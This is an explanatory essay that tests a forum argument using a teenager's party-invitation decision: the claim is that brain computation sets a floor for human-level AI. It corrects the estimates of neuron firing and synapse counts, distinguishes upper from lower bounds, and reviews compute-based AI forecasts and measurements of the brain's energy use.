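# Does the brain's computation during one everyday decision set a minimum for human-level AI?

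## The argument from the party invitation

Forecasters who want to know when machines might match people at intellectual work often start with the human brain, because it is a working example of human-level ability and an estimate of how many operations it performs per second can be compared with the speed of computers. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts by asking when the available hardware would equal the brain. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the main ways of estimating the brain's computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in when AI systems would be able to do various human tasks.

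Carlsmith wanted to know how much computing power would be enough. Hastings, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, tried to say how much would be too little, and did it in a few lines of a "quick take", the forum's name for a short informal post. The case is deliberately ordinary. Carl, a fairly popular teenager, has to decide whether to invite Bob to this weekend's party, and he ponders it for an afternoon. Four very rough numbers then give the size of the computation:

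10^11 neurons × 10^2 firings per second × 10^4 inputs per neuron × 10^5 seconds = 10^22 calculations

A neuron is a brain cell that fires, or sends out a brief electrical signal, depending on the signals that reach it from other neurons. Those signals arrive at connections called synapses, so one "calculation" here is one synaptic event: one signal from one neuron arriving at one connection. (10^5 seconds is nearly 28 hours, which is a long afternoon. Five hours would bring the total down to about 2 × 10^21, and nothing in the argument turns on the difference.)

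Hastings then claims that no version of Carl, "mechanical or biological", could get by on 10^15 calculations. Such a Carl would sooner or later lose badly in the politics of the high school. Set out in order, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The count is right. Carl's brain performed about 10^22 operations that afternoon.
2. Those operations went into the decision about Bob.
3. Evolution tuned the human brain for decisions of this kind.
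4. If there were a much cheaper way to decide equally well, somebody would probably be using it already, and would be more popular.
5. Therefore a Carl who spends only 10^15 operations on the invitation loses to the Carls who spend more.

The post presents only the count and the absence of a method that takes less computation as assumptions. Hastings suspects that the brain is tuned for such questions, because people seem naturally inclined to spend enormous amounts of time on them, alone or in groups (the example is the six-hour telephone call before the prom). The post never argues for the second premise. It treats everything Carl's brain did while he was pondering as computation used for the pondering.

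The replies disputed the count, the assumption that all the computation counted went into the decision about Bob, and the claim that a method needing less computation would already be making somebody more popular. None of them questioned whether evolution tuned the brain for such decisions. One reply objected that neurons fire far less than a hundred times a second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, puts the average at roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Hastings accepted the correction but thought that errors in the other direction had roughly cancelled it. The same reply pointed out that a brain does many other things during those hours. A second reply said that looks, physique and parents' money account for much of a teenager's popularity, however the teenager thinks. It added that a machine could learn how to be popular from the experience of many robots in many high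 schools, and could then outdo Carl with little computation, since Carl gets at most four years of practice.

### Training compute and compute per decision

The last of those replies depends on a distinction between learning how to decide and deciding.

Computer arithmetic is usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and a machine's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these operations it performs each second. People who compare brains with computers often count one synaptic event as roughly one FLOP. By that convention, Carl's brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s.

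Suppose Carl stops pondering and adopts a rule. He rates each possible guest on three things: how much he likes them, how likely they are to start a fight, and how many friends they will bring. He multiplies each rating by a weight (negative for the fights), adds up the results, and invites anyone whose total is above zero. This takes three multiplications and two additions, or 5 FLOP, not counting the comparison with zero. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation an agent may face, so Carl's rule is a policy, and its compute per decision is 5 FLOP.

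Finding the weights also takes compute. Suppose a program finds them by going through the records of 1,000 past invitations 100 times, using 20 FLOP per record each time. This training takes 2 million FLOP and happens once, after which each new guest again takes 5 FLOP. Real systems also need compute both for training and for each decision, and training usually takes far more. Open Philanthropy notes that training a system means running it over and over, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind trained on about 5 million games.

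The 10^22 in Hastings's argument is the compute for one decision. If Carl's life up to the age of sixteen counts as his training, then at the same rate his training compute is about 5 × 10^25, some 5,000 times the compute for the afternoon. Hastings ends the quick take by asking what model predicts that the best party planning takes as much computation as learning the statistics of human language well enough to parrot most of human knowledge. The prediction seems odd partly because it compares the compute for a single decision with the compute for training a language model, which is done once. A like-for-like comparison would put Carl's afternoon beside the compute a trained language model uses to answer one question.

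### One decision or a whole agent

Hastings does not separate a conclusion about a task from one about agents. The first is that deciding well whether to invite Bob takes something like 10^22 operations, or at any rate far more than 10^15. The second is that no agent running on much less computation than a brain could be human-level. Readers interested in AI want the second conclusion, but the party example supports only the first.

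Treating the brain's computation during this decision as a minimum for human-level AI requires further assumptions. "Human-level" has to include being good at high school politics, which many definitions leave out. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an essay on how large a computer artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need, defines the standard as the ability to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, which a machine could meet while being very bad at choosing party guests.

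The 10^22 figure is a total number of operations, while people normally state an agent's computing needs as a speed. A computer running at about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s would perform 10^22 operations in a year, which would be too late for the party. The total implies a required speed of 10^17 FLOP/s only if the machine must also answer by the end of Carl's afternoon.

The conclusion about the invitation could also be false while the conclusion about human-level AI is true. Perhaps a good decision about Bob takes almost no computation, while seeing, walking or doing physics at a human level does need a machine as powerful as a brain. Showing that decisions about invitations take little computation would therefore refute Hastings's example, but would not by itself show that human-level agents need little computation.

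### What a budget shows about the minimum

Both conclusions are claims about a minimum amount of compute. Let E be an environment, which for Carl consists of the school, the party, the deadline and the other teenagers with their own plans. Let p be a level of performance in E, such as staying as popular as Carl is. Then C_min(E, p) is the least compute per decision with which any program can reach performance p in E. Training compute is counted separately.

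Now suppose that somebody observes a brain reaching p in E on a budget of C operations. One program with cost C does the job, so the cheapest program that does it costs C or less:

C_min(E, p) ≤ C

The observation shows only that C is a sufficient budget for reaching p, so C_min(E, p) ≤ C. A floor, or lower bound, is the reverse inequality, C_min(E, p) ≥ C. Proving it requires showing that every program with a smaller budget falls short of p, including programs that nobody has written. No number of successes with budget C can show this. Even if every teenager in the country used 10^22 operations on every invitation, 10^12 might still be enough.

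People who estimate the brain's compute mostly treat their estimates as an upper bound on what human-level AI needs, not a minimum. None of the methods that Open Philanthropy reviewed directly shows the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. If the methods are sound, they show that certain amounts of compute are enough, given the right software. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also treats the brain's compute as an upper bound on what an AGI needs, and says that everyone agrees up to this point.

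The same essay illustrates how loose an upper bound can be. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in its processor, which takes a few steps. It can also simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated calculator multiply them. The simulation gives the right answer but takes orders of magnitude more computation. An observer who saw only the simulation would greatly overestimate the computation needed to multiply two numbers. The essay suggests that copying the brain neuron by neuron is wasteful in a similar way, perhaps by a factor of 100, though it explicitly offers that figure without justification.

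So even an accurate count of Carl's operations cannot establish a minimum by itself. The minimum depends on the fourth premise, that no route to the decision takes far fewer operations. Hastings does not need this premise to hold exactly. The losing Carl has 10^15 operations, ten million times fewer than the usual 10^22. If somebody found a way to make the decision with a thousandth of the usual operations, the argument would survive, because 10^19 is still far above 10^15. It fails only if some route reduces the operations by the full factor of ten million.

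That is a very large factor, but imagining Carl with less time to decide doesn't show that the claim is true. C_min covers all methods, including programs designed from the start to use only 10^15 operations. At 10^17 operations per second, Carl's brain performs 10^15 in a hundredth of a second. He would choose badly if he had to decide that quickly, but this only shows that the brain's own method works badly when it is stopped almost immediately.

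Hastings had a good reason to choose a party invitation, however. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes a school of thought on which machines will eventually be dramatically more efficient than brains, because evolution barely selected for skill at writing computer code or inventing technology. That reasoning doesn't apply to a task for which evolution did shape the brain, and Hastings picked the invitation because it seems to be one. As a result, the conclusion covers only tasks of that kind. The essay also describes a rival school, which holds that machines will stay much less efficient than brains for a long time, because evolution built so much finely adjusted machinery into brains. That is a prediction about what engineers will manage to build, and it gives no reason to rule out a program that needs less computation than the brain.

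### How good is the evidence that no cheaper route exists?

Hastings argues that teenagers want to be popular and that a way of deciding with less computation would give them an advantage, so if one existed, someone would have it. Arguments of this form have some force, but they have failed in a case where the stakes were high and the search was long.

The school method of multiplication, which people have used for millennia, takes about n² single-digit multiplications to multiply two n-digit numbers. Mathematicians long suspected that no method could be faster. Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* recounts that the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured this at a Moscow seminar in 1960. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, refuted the conjecture within a week.

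To multiply 12 by 34, for example, the school method needs four products of single digits, 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method computes only the first and last of these, 3 and 8. For the middle part, it adds the digits of each number and multiplies the sums, (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21, then subtracts 3 and 8 to get 10. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408, with three multiplications instead of four. The saving grows when the method is repeated on the halves of longer numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million single-digit multiplications by the school method and fewer than 57,000 by Karatsuba's. The method was published in Karatsuba and Ofman's two-page paper *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (1962). Mathematicians have since found faster methods, but they still have not proved what the minimum is.

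The episode also gives Hastings some support. Karatsuba's method requires extra bookkeeping, and according to Scientific American, the programming language Python switches to it only at around 630 digits. For shorter numbers the old method is still better in practice, so through long use people had settled on a good procedure for the calculations they actually did. If deciding on a party invitation is like multiplying short numbers, the brain's method may be hard to improve on by much.

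The competitive argument has a more serious gap, which is that every rival Carl has ever had was another person, with a brain made of neurons and a few years of school in which to learn. If such a person could have found and used a method that took less computation, it would have spread, or at least there would have been something to gain from it. But C_min also covers programs that need fast electronic arithmetic or the pooled experience of a million other schools. Nobody in the school could have used those programs, so their absence from the playground is no evidence against them.

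## Neuron counts: how many operations the brain performs, and what forecasters infer

Hastings multiplied four numbers to reach 10^22, and only the number of neurons is about right. Open Philanthropy cites a count of 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, which is close enough to 10^11 for such a rough calculation. A five-hour afternoon is 1.8 × 10^4 seconds, not 10^5. The number of inputs per neuron is probably a few times too high, and the firing rate at least fifty times too high.

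### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire 100 times a second, but the average rate is far lower. A neuron needs a few thousandths of a second to recover after firing, so a normal neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* combines this limit with evidence that about 90% of neurons rarely fire, and arrives at 100 firings a second as a high upper bound on the average. A brain would reach Hastings's figure only if the remaining 10% of its neurons fired continuously at their maximum rate.

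The brain's energy supply gives a better estimate of how often neurons fire. Each firing lets charged particles through the neuron's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie compared the energy the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) consumes with the energy needed for one firing. By his figures, which AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) sets out, the neocortex has enough energy for about 0.16 firings per neuron per second. Open Philanthropy reports that, by the same figures, an average of 13 firings a second would take more energy than the whole body uses.

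AI Impacts extends the estimate from the neocortex to the whole brain. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. If energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate, the average rate r for the whole brain follows:

0.44 = (0.8 × 0.16) / r, so r = 0.29 firings per second

Lennie's figures make it unlikely that cortical neurons fire much more than once a second on average. Using 1 instead of 0.16 for the cortical rate gives a high estimate of 1.82 firings a second per neuron across the whole brain.

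Direct recordings suggest higher rates. Researchers showed natural scenes to cats and macaques and measured averages of about 4 firings a second in the cats' visual cortex and 18 in the macaques'. But they recorded only neurons that responded to the pictures, and such experiments tend to miss the silent 90% of neurons. Dividing by ten to allow for this gives roughly the same range as the energy calculation. AI Impacts bases its estimate of an average of 0.1 to 2 firings a second on these two lines of reasoning, both of which it calls relatively weak.

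### The corrected total

Hastings's figure of 10^4 inputs per neuron implies 10^15 synapses in the whole brain, the top of the 10^14 to 10^15 range that Carlsmith found in the literature. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, or about 1,800 to 3,200 inputs per neuron. The table shows how the total changes as better estimates replace the original ones.

| Inputs | Synapses | Firings per second | Synaptic events per second | Time in seconds | Total |
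|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings | 10^15 | 100 | 10^17 | 10^5 | 10^22 |
| The same, for five hours | 10^15 | 100 | 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^4 | 2 × 10^21 |
| With firing rates from AI Impacts | 10^15 | 0.29 to 1.82 | 3 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^4 | 5 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19 |
| With synapses from AI Impacts too | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 | 0.1 to 2 | 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^4 | 3 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
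| Open Philanthropy | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 10^13 to 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^4 | 2 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 |

Correcting only the time and the firing rate gives 5 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19 synaptic events, about 300 to 2,000 times fewer than 10^22. The estimates in the lower rows go down to a few times 10^17.

This matters because the losing Carl is still limited to 10^15 operations. At the corrected rate, a brain takes between half a second and three and a half seconds to perform that many, rather than a hundredth of a second. It is therefore much less obvious that a Carl who spends a second or two of brain activity on Bob will eventually lose to the Carls who ponder all afternoon, though he may.

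The saving that would refute the claim also shrinks, from a factor of ten million to a factor between 5,000 and 33,000. Hastings could restore the old ratio by lowering the loser's budget to about 10^12, but that would also make the proposed floor a thousand times lower.

### Why 10^17 seemed to agree with AI Impacts

The figure of 10^17 operations a second falls inside AI Impacts' range for the brain, 0.9 to 33 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so Hastings believed that other errors had cancelled out the error in the firing rate.

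However, the other numbers in the calculation don't offset this error, because the number of neurons and the number of inputs per neuron are, if anything, also too high. Correcting them lowers the figure further, and the agreement comes instead from a change of units.

AI Impacts first estimated how many messages pass between neurons each second. It multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 firings a second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 messages. Each message is a synaptic event, which is what Hastings set out to count, and Hastings's figure of 10^17 is 160 to 5,600 times larger.

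AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* then converts the brain's messages into FLOP. Engineers test how well a supercomputer moves information around by timing a search through a large random network. They give the result in traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link between two points of the network. Among eight supercomputers, the median was 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP per traversed edge. Counting each traversed edge as one message and multiplying the brain's messages by 530 gives the range that Hastings cited.

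The ratio describes how engineers balance communication against arithmetic when they build supercomputers. It suggests that a supercomputer that can pass as many messages as a brain can typically also perform around 10^17 FLOP/s, whether or not its task requires them. AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar ratio. Hastings counted far too many events and treated each as one operation, while AI Impacts counted far fewer and treated each as 530. Hastings's overcount and AI Impacts' multiplier have roughly the same effect on the total, so the match between the two estimates is not evidence of how much the brain computes.

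A better defence of 10^17 is that one synaptic event may do more than a single arithmetic operation can reproduce. If it takes 100 FLOP to capture what an event does, then 10^15 events a second correspond to 10^17 FLOP/s. Whether it takes that many depends on how synapses work, which Carlsmith spent much of his report on.

### How much would be enough

Carlsmith used four methods. He relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic that a computer model of the brain's signalling would need. When a signal reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. A simple model does this with one addition, so the low estimate in the Open Philanthropy report is 1 FLOP for each of these events. In a real synapse, the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul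 Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOP, partly to allow for what he may have missed. With 10^13 to 10^15 events a second, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. A standard simplified neuron model, which adds up incoming signals until they cross a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of specific ions through the neuron's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^17 for the whole brain. Both totals fall within Carlsmith's range.

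In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed as much, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a far smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. Open Philanthropy treats the result as a hint of hidden complexity, but not as strong evidence by itself, because it was new and unpublished and a more thorough search might find a smaller network that does the same job.

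Carlsmith also gave a reason to doubt that the complexity inside a neuron adds so much. A neuron receives its inputs on a tree of branches called dendrites. In his illustration, a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one further operation takes 1,010 FLOP to model. A neuron that first processes the inputs in ten separate branches can do more interesting things, but takes only 1,120. The argument is weaker if the model must recompute every branch each millisecond, since most synapses receive no signal in most milliseconds.

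Carlsmith's functional method starts with the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain whose function engineers can already reproduce, and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer needs 10^9 calculations a second to do what the retina does, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.

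The limit method uses a law of physics, Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. One estimate puts this minimum at about 1.3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 2 × 10^22 bits each second. The communication method, the last of the four, is used to estimate computation from message traffic. Carlsmith's example is AI Impacts' conversion from TEPS, which Hastings also appealed to, and Carlsmith says he has not vetted it.

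He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. At 10^15 FLOP/s, five hours of thinking take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is within the corrected range for Carl's afternoon.

In the Open Philanthropy report, Carlsmith compares all four methods to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows that 100,000 bricks are enough to build a new bridge, but not the smallest number that would work. So when he discusses the probability that more than 10^21 is "required", he is asking whether 10^21 would be enough, not what the minimum is.

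The phrase "lower bound" occurs in this literature with other meanings. Sarpeshkar gives 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s as a lower bound on what the brain itself computes. AI Impacts describes its message count as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate the brain's neurons and connections. Both bounds apply to brains or copies of brains, and a program that chooses party guests need not be a copy of a brain.

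Carlsmith reports, but did not investigate, one opinion that would help Hastings. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and also use most of its resources. For a task like that, the amount of computation the brain uses would be close to the true minimum. Hastings in effect proposes that party invitations are such a task, but a neuron count cannot establish how efficient the brain's methods are or how much of its resources the task uses.

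### From the brain to a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes thinks even the lower part of Carlsmith's range is generous. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he puts the number of synapses at 10^14, because the larger figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from rounding up several times. He also prefers 0.1 firings a second to 1. This lowers his range to 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events a second, and he is comfortable counting each event as 1 FLOP.

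He suggests saving a further factor of 100 by not copying the brain neuron by neuron. In December 2025 he added an example of such savings from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 generally ran at 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful imitation of it needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but less faithful imitations played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

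Byrnes keeps 10^14 FLOP/s as an upper bound on what a human-level AGI needs, and calls it very conservative. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, runs at about that speed (8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s). He gave a 75% chance that one PC with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making the software efficient.

If his factor of 100 is right, it weakens the party argument more than the corrected firing rate does. It would lower the estimate to 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP over an afternoon. That is only 2 to 20 times the losing Carl's 10^15 FLOP, even though it counts the whole brain and not just the part thinking about Bob. But the factor is a guess, and the video-game example shows only that savings of this size happen when people imitate machines they understand better than anyone understands the brain.

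A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the graphics card could not do the job. It reaches 10^14 FLOP/s only when multiplying dense tables of numbers, in which nearly every entry matters. The brain's connections are sparse, because each neuron links to only a few of its possible partners. A dense table covering the cortex would need at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses, and most entries would be zero. Updating 10^15 entries a hundred times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s. The card can also fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory, while the commenter's model would need 10^14, so by that measure running one brain would take 100 cards.

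Byrnes replied that the brain's useful knowledge is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests, so the software would not have to fetch so much. He had put that knowledge at no more than about 10 gigabytes. In June 2024 he raised the figure to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The commenter answered that a circuit that stores its information compactly generally needs more computation to use it.

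The objection matters to anyone who plans to run a brain-like program on a gaming PC. It gives Hastings little support, even though the 10^17 in the party argument also came from multiplying 10^15 by 100. In the commenter's version, most of those operations multiply by zero because graphics cards handle sparse networks inefficiently, and a better chip could skip them.

### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

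Physics offers a stronger case for treating the brain's budget as nearly minimal. The essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain wastes little energy. It estimates that sending signals reliably along the brain's wiring takes at least about 1 watt, and that the arithmetic at its synapses takes at least 0.1 to 1 watt if each synapse performs the equivalent of a rough 8-bit multiplication. It puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, which would be within roughly a factor of ten of the physical minimum for a machine of its size and design. The essay infers that if brains are this efficient, AGI will have to be brain-like and use computing power in brain-like ways.

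Byrnes disputes the use of such limits. When a neuron sends a signal along its axon, it uses energy to move a bit from one place to another without computing anything. If the brain used most of its energy on computation near the Landauer limit, each firing would have to perform millions of FLOP of unavoidable work, which he finds hard to believe.

Even if the energy figures are right, they show only how much energy each operation uses, not how many operations a task needs. A factory could use the least possible electricity to make each bolt and still put far more bolts in a chair than it needs. *Brain Efficiency* lists the suitability of learned algorithms to important tasks as a distinct kind of efficiency, which it says it does not directly address. Whether the brain's operation count sets a minimum for a decision about party invitations depends on this kind of efficiency.

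### What forecasters did with the numbers

Moravec used his 10^14 calculations a second as a central guess at what human-level AI needs. In a 1998 article he expected cheap machines to reach the required power in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was good, since the RTX 4090, a graphics card people were buying for gaming by 2023, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. He recognised that machines would need software too, but thought that computing power determined how fast AI advanced. The brain figure therefore also works as a practical minimum, because on this view AI should not arrive much before the hardware does.

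Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used brain compute in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" to estimate when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her central guess was that the finished system would need about as much compute to run as the brain uses, with a wide range on either side. She then estimated how much more it would take to train. In Open Philanthropy's example of this gap, an image-recognition network called ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

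The training estimates came from several anchors. The lowest was the computation one human brain does while growing up, which is 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. The highest was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra spread her probability over these and intermediate estimates, and her median date was around 2050.

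Because the anchors are so far apart, the choice of multiplier matters more than the brain's speed. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* uses the example of an engineer. Growing from birth into a competent engineer at age 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the adult's work. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the same ratio might be several hundred million for AI. At 10^14 FLOP/s, a year's work is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Training would then take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP with the human ratio and about 10^30 FLOP with a ratio of 300 million. These estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million, although both assume the same brain speed.

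Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power becomes available, how fast knowledge of cognition and algorithms grows, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. In his view, ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the prediction. Forecasters can extrapolate the growth in computing power from a graph, but he argued that they have no comparable graph for knowledge and know almost nothing about how the requirement falls as knowledge grows. He considers the brain's compute neither a minimum nor a useful central estimate, and has said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* cites a reply that just processing live video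 would take more operations than the chip can perform, and adds that the chip's 16 megabytes of memory probably couldn't hold what a person knows.

Yudkowsky's criticism of the method is more persuasive than his example. It also applies in both directions, because a new way of building AI might need far less computation than present methods, or it might need more, as deep learning turned out to need more than Moravec expected.

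Karnofsky argued that biological anchors can bound the date of transformative AI, though he accepted that they can't pinpoint it. If developers can afford to train a brain-sized system on a very generous budget, it would be surprising if they still lacked the computing power for transformative AI. The brain-based figures therefore give a rough upper limit on the computing power needed. Much of Yudkowsky's criticism leaves this argument intact, because better algorithms would only bring the date forward, but the argument still depends on people finding software that can use the hardware.

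Some people use the numbers less cautiously. When Byrnes wrote in January 2023, the median forecast from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is above the whole of Carlsmith's range from the mechanistic method. Byrnes thought it was at least 3,000 times too high, and suspected that the forecasters were assuming no important improvements in algorithms. Whoever is right, the Metaculus figure is a forecast of how much computation engineers will end up using, and a program that needs less could exist without their having found it.

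## Measurements on people: how much of the brain and of the time one decision takes

Even on the corrected count, Carl's brain processed about 5 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19 synaptic events in the five hours he spent on Bob. During those hours he was also breathing, sitting upright, hearing the traffic and probably thinking about other things. If only a small share of the events had anything to do with Bob, the decision used only that share, and the proposed minimum is lower by the same proportion.

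Nobody can count the synaptic events that concern Bob, but researchers can measure how much extra energy a brain uses during a task, how much information people's behaviour conveys, and which parts of the brain carry signals about a choice. The share of the brain's activity that concerns Bob looks very different depending on which of these they measure.

### The extra energy a task uses

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose from the blood and stores very little of it, so its glucose uptake is a good guide to its energy use. To measure the uptake, researchers inject a weakly radioactive imitation of glucose. Brain cells take it in and begin to break it down, but the process stops after an early step and leaves it trapped in the cell. A positron emission tomography (PET) scanner then detects the radiation, which is strongest where cells used the most glucose. Older scans gave one picture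 of a whole session, while newer ones can follow changes from minute to minute.

*The metabolic costs of cognition*, a 2025 review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, concludes that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest. The review takes this figure from a 2010 article by the neurologist Marcus Raichle. *The Role of Motivation, Glucose and Self-Control in the Antisaccade Task* cites a range of estimates, from 0.5% to 12%. In *Brains are expensive, but cognition is often cheap* (2025), Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka found that tasks typically raise the brain's total energy use slightly or not at all. Only a few of the studies they reviewed measured the whole brain, and those results ranged from no significant change to an increase of about 10%.

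One of their examples resembles Carl's situation because it involves hours of hard thought in a chair. When researchers measured professional chess players during a match in the laboratory, the players did not use significantly more energy than when they sat and rested. Many people believe that chess players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments, but Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka suspect that any extra energy players use there comes from stress.

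One simple way to estimate how much computation Carl's decision took is to count everything his brain did that afternoon. Another is to count only the energy his brain used beyond what it would have used anyway, and to treat 5% more energy as 5% more operations.

| Estimate of the brain's operations in five hours | Charging everything | Charging the extra 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Time and firing rate corrected | 5 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
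| Lowest figure from Open Philanthropy's ranges | 2 × 10^17 | 10^16 |
| With Byrnes's guess that software could save a factor of 100 | 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Counting only the extra 5% divides the estimate by 20, a much smaller correction than the one for firing rates. With the figures in the first row, the decision still takes 250 to 1,500 times as many operations as the losing Carl's 10^15. It fits within that limit only with Byrnes's unproven reduction. If the energy measurements are a fair guide to computation, the objection about unrelated brain activity weakens Hastings only to a limited extent.

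### Why 5% of the energy is not 5% of the computation

The brain uses part of its energy for upkeep. Jamadar and colleagues report that grey matter, which contains the bodies of the neurons and most of their synapses, uses about 70% of its energy for signalling. Transmission at synapses accounts for 49 of those 70 percentage points, the firing of neurons for 9, and calcium activity and the recycling of chemical messengers for the rest. Most of the other 30% keeps each cell at its resting voltage, ready to fire, and the remainder goes to housekeeping. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, uses only 18% of its energy for signalling.

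Upkeep probably takes about the same amount of energy whether or not Carl is thinking about Bob. If so, all the extra energy goes into signalling, and a 5% rise in grey matter's total energy use means a 7% rise in the energy used for signalling. If the synapses use all of the extra energy, their activity rises by about 10%.

Changes in different regions also partly cancel out in the total. When people turn to a task, glucose use rises in the regions that handle it and falls in the default mode network, a group of regions that is more active at rest. Suppose that regions using a fifth of the brain's energy increase their consumption by 40%, while regions using another fifth reduce theirs by 15%. The increase adds 8% to the total and the reduction takes away 3%, so a scanner shows a net rise of 5% although far more of the activity has changed. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka put the largest rise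 in energy use within a region at about 50%. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* argues against the view that thinking takes almost no extra energy, on the ground that local increases in demand for glucose are substantial. Both claims can be true, because demand can rise substantially in particular regions while the whole brain's energy use barely changes.

Energy use also depends on factors other than the amount of computation. Carrying signals over long distances in the brain takes up to 35 times as much energy as local computation, according to Jamadar and colleagues. *Considering metabolism in cognitive models*, an LMU university account of work by the philosophers Philipp Haueis and David Colaço, gives the example of thick nerve fibres, which are faster than thin ones but transmit less information per unit of energy. A task that relies on local circuits could therefore involve a lot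 of computation while barely raising total energy use. Jamadar and colleagues also cite an analysis suggesting that the brain's energy-intensive background activity keeps it ready to increase local computation quickly for a modest amount of extra energy.

The brain may even change what it is doing completely while using only a little more energy. In one experiment that Jamadar and colleagues describe, brain activity reorganised mostly when people switched from rest to an easy version of a task, and making the task harder added little. If pondering Bob is like this, a scanner could detect that Carl had started thinking about the party, but not how hard he was thinking.

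### What the brain does at rest

The 5% figure is also hard to interpret because it comes from a comparison with rest, and people asked to do nothing in a scanner don't stop thinking. Their minds wander to memories and plans, and a teenager with a party on Saturday may well be thinking about who should come. The default mode network, which is active during rest, overlaps with the regions that become active when people think about what others believe and want. Many of the studies behind the energy estimates compared rest with watching flashing patterns or playing Tetris. Those comparisons are a poor guide to the energy used in thinking about a friend, because some of that thinking may also happen during rest and so be subtracted.

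*Neuroscience of Behavior* describes much of the brain's energy-intensive activity as maintaining plans and goals and letting an animal weigh alternatives before it moves. If this is right, counting only the extra 5% toward Carl's decision leaves out most of the thinking.

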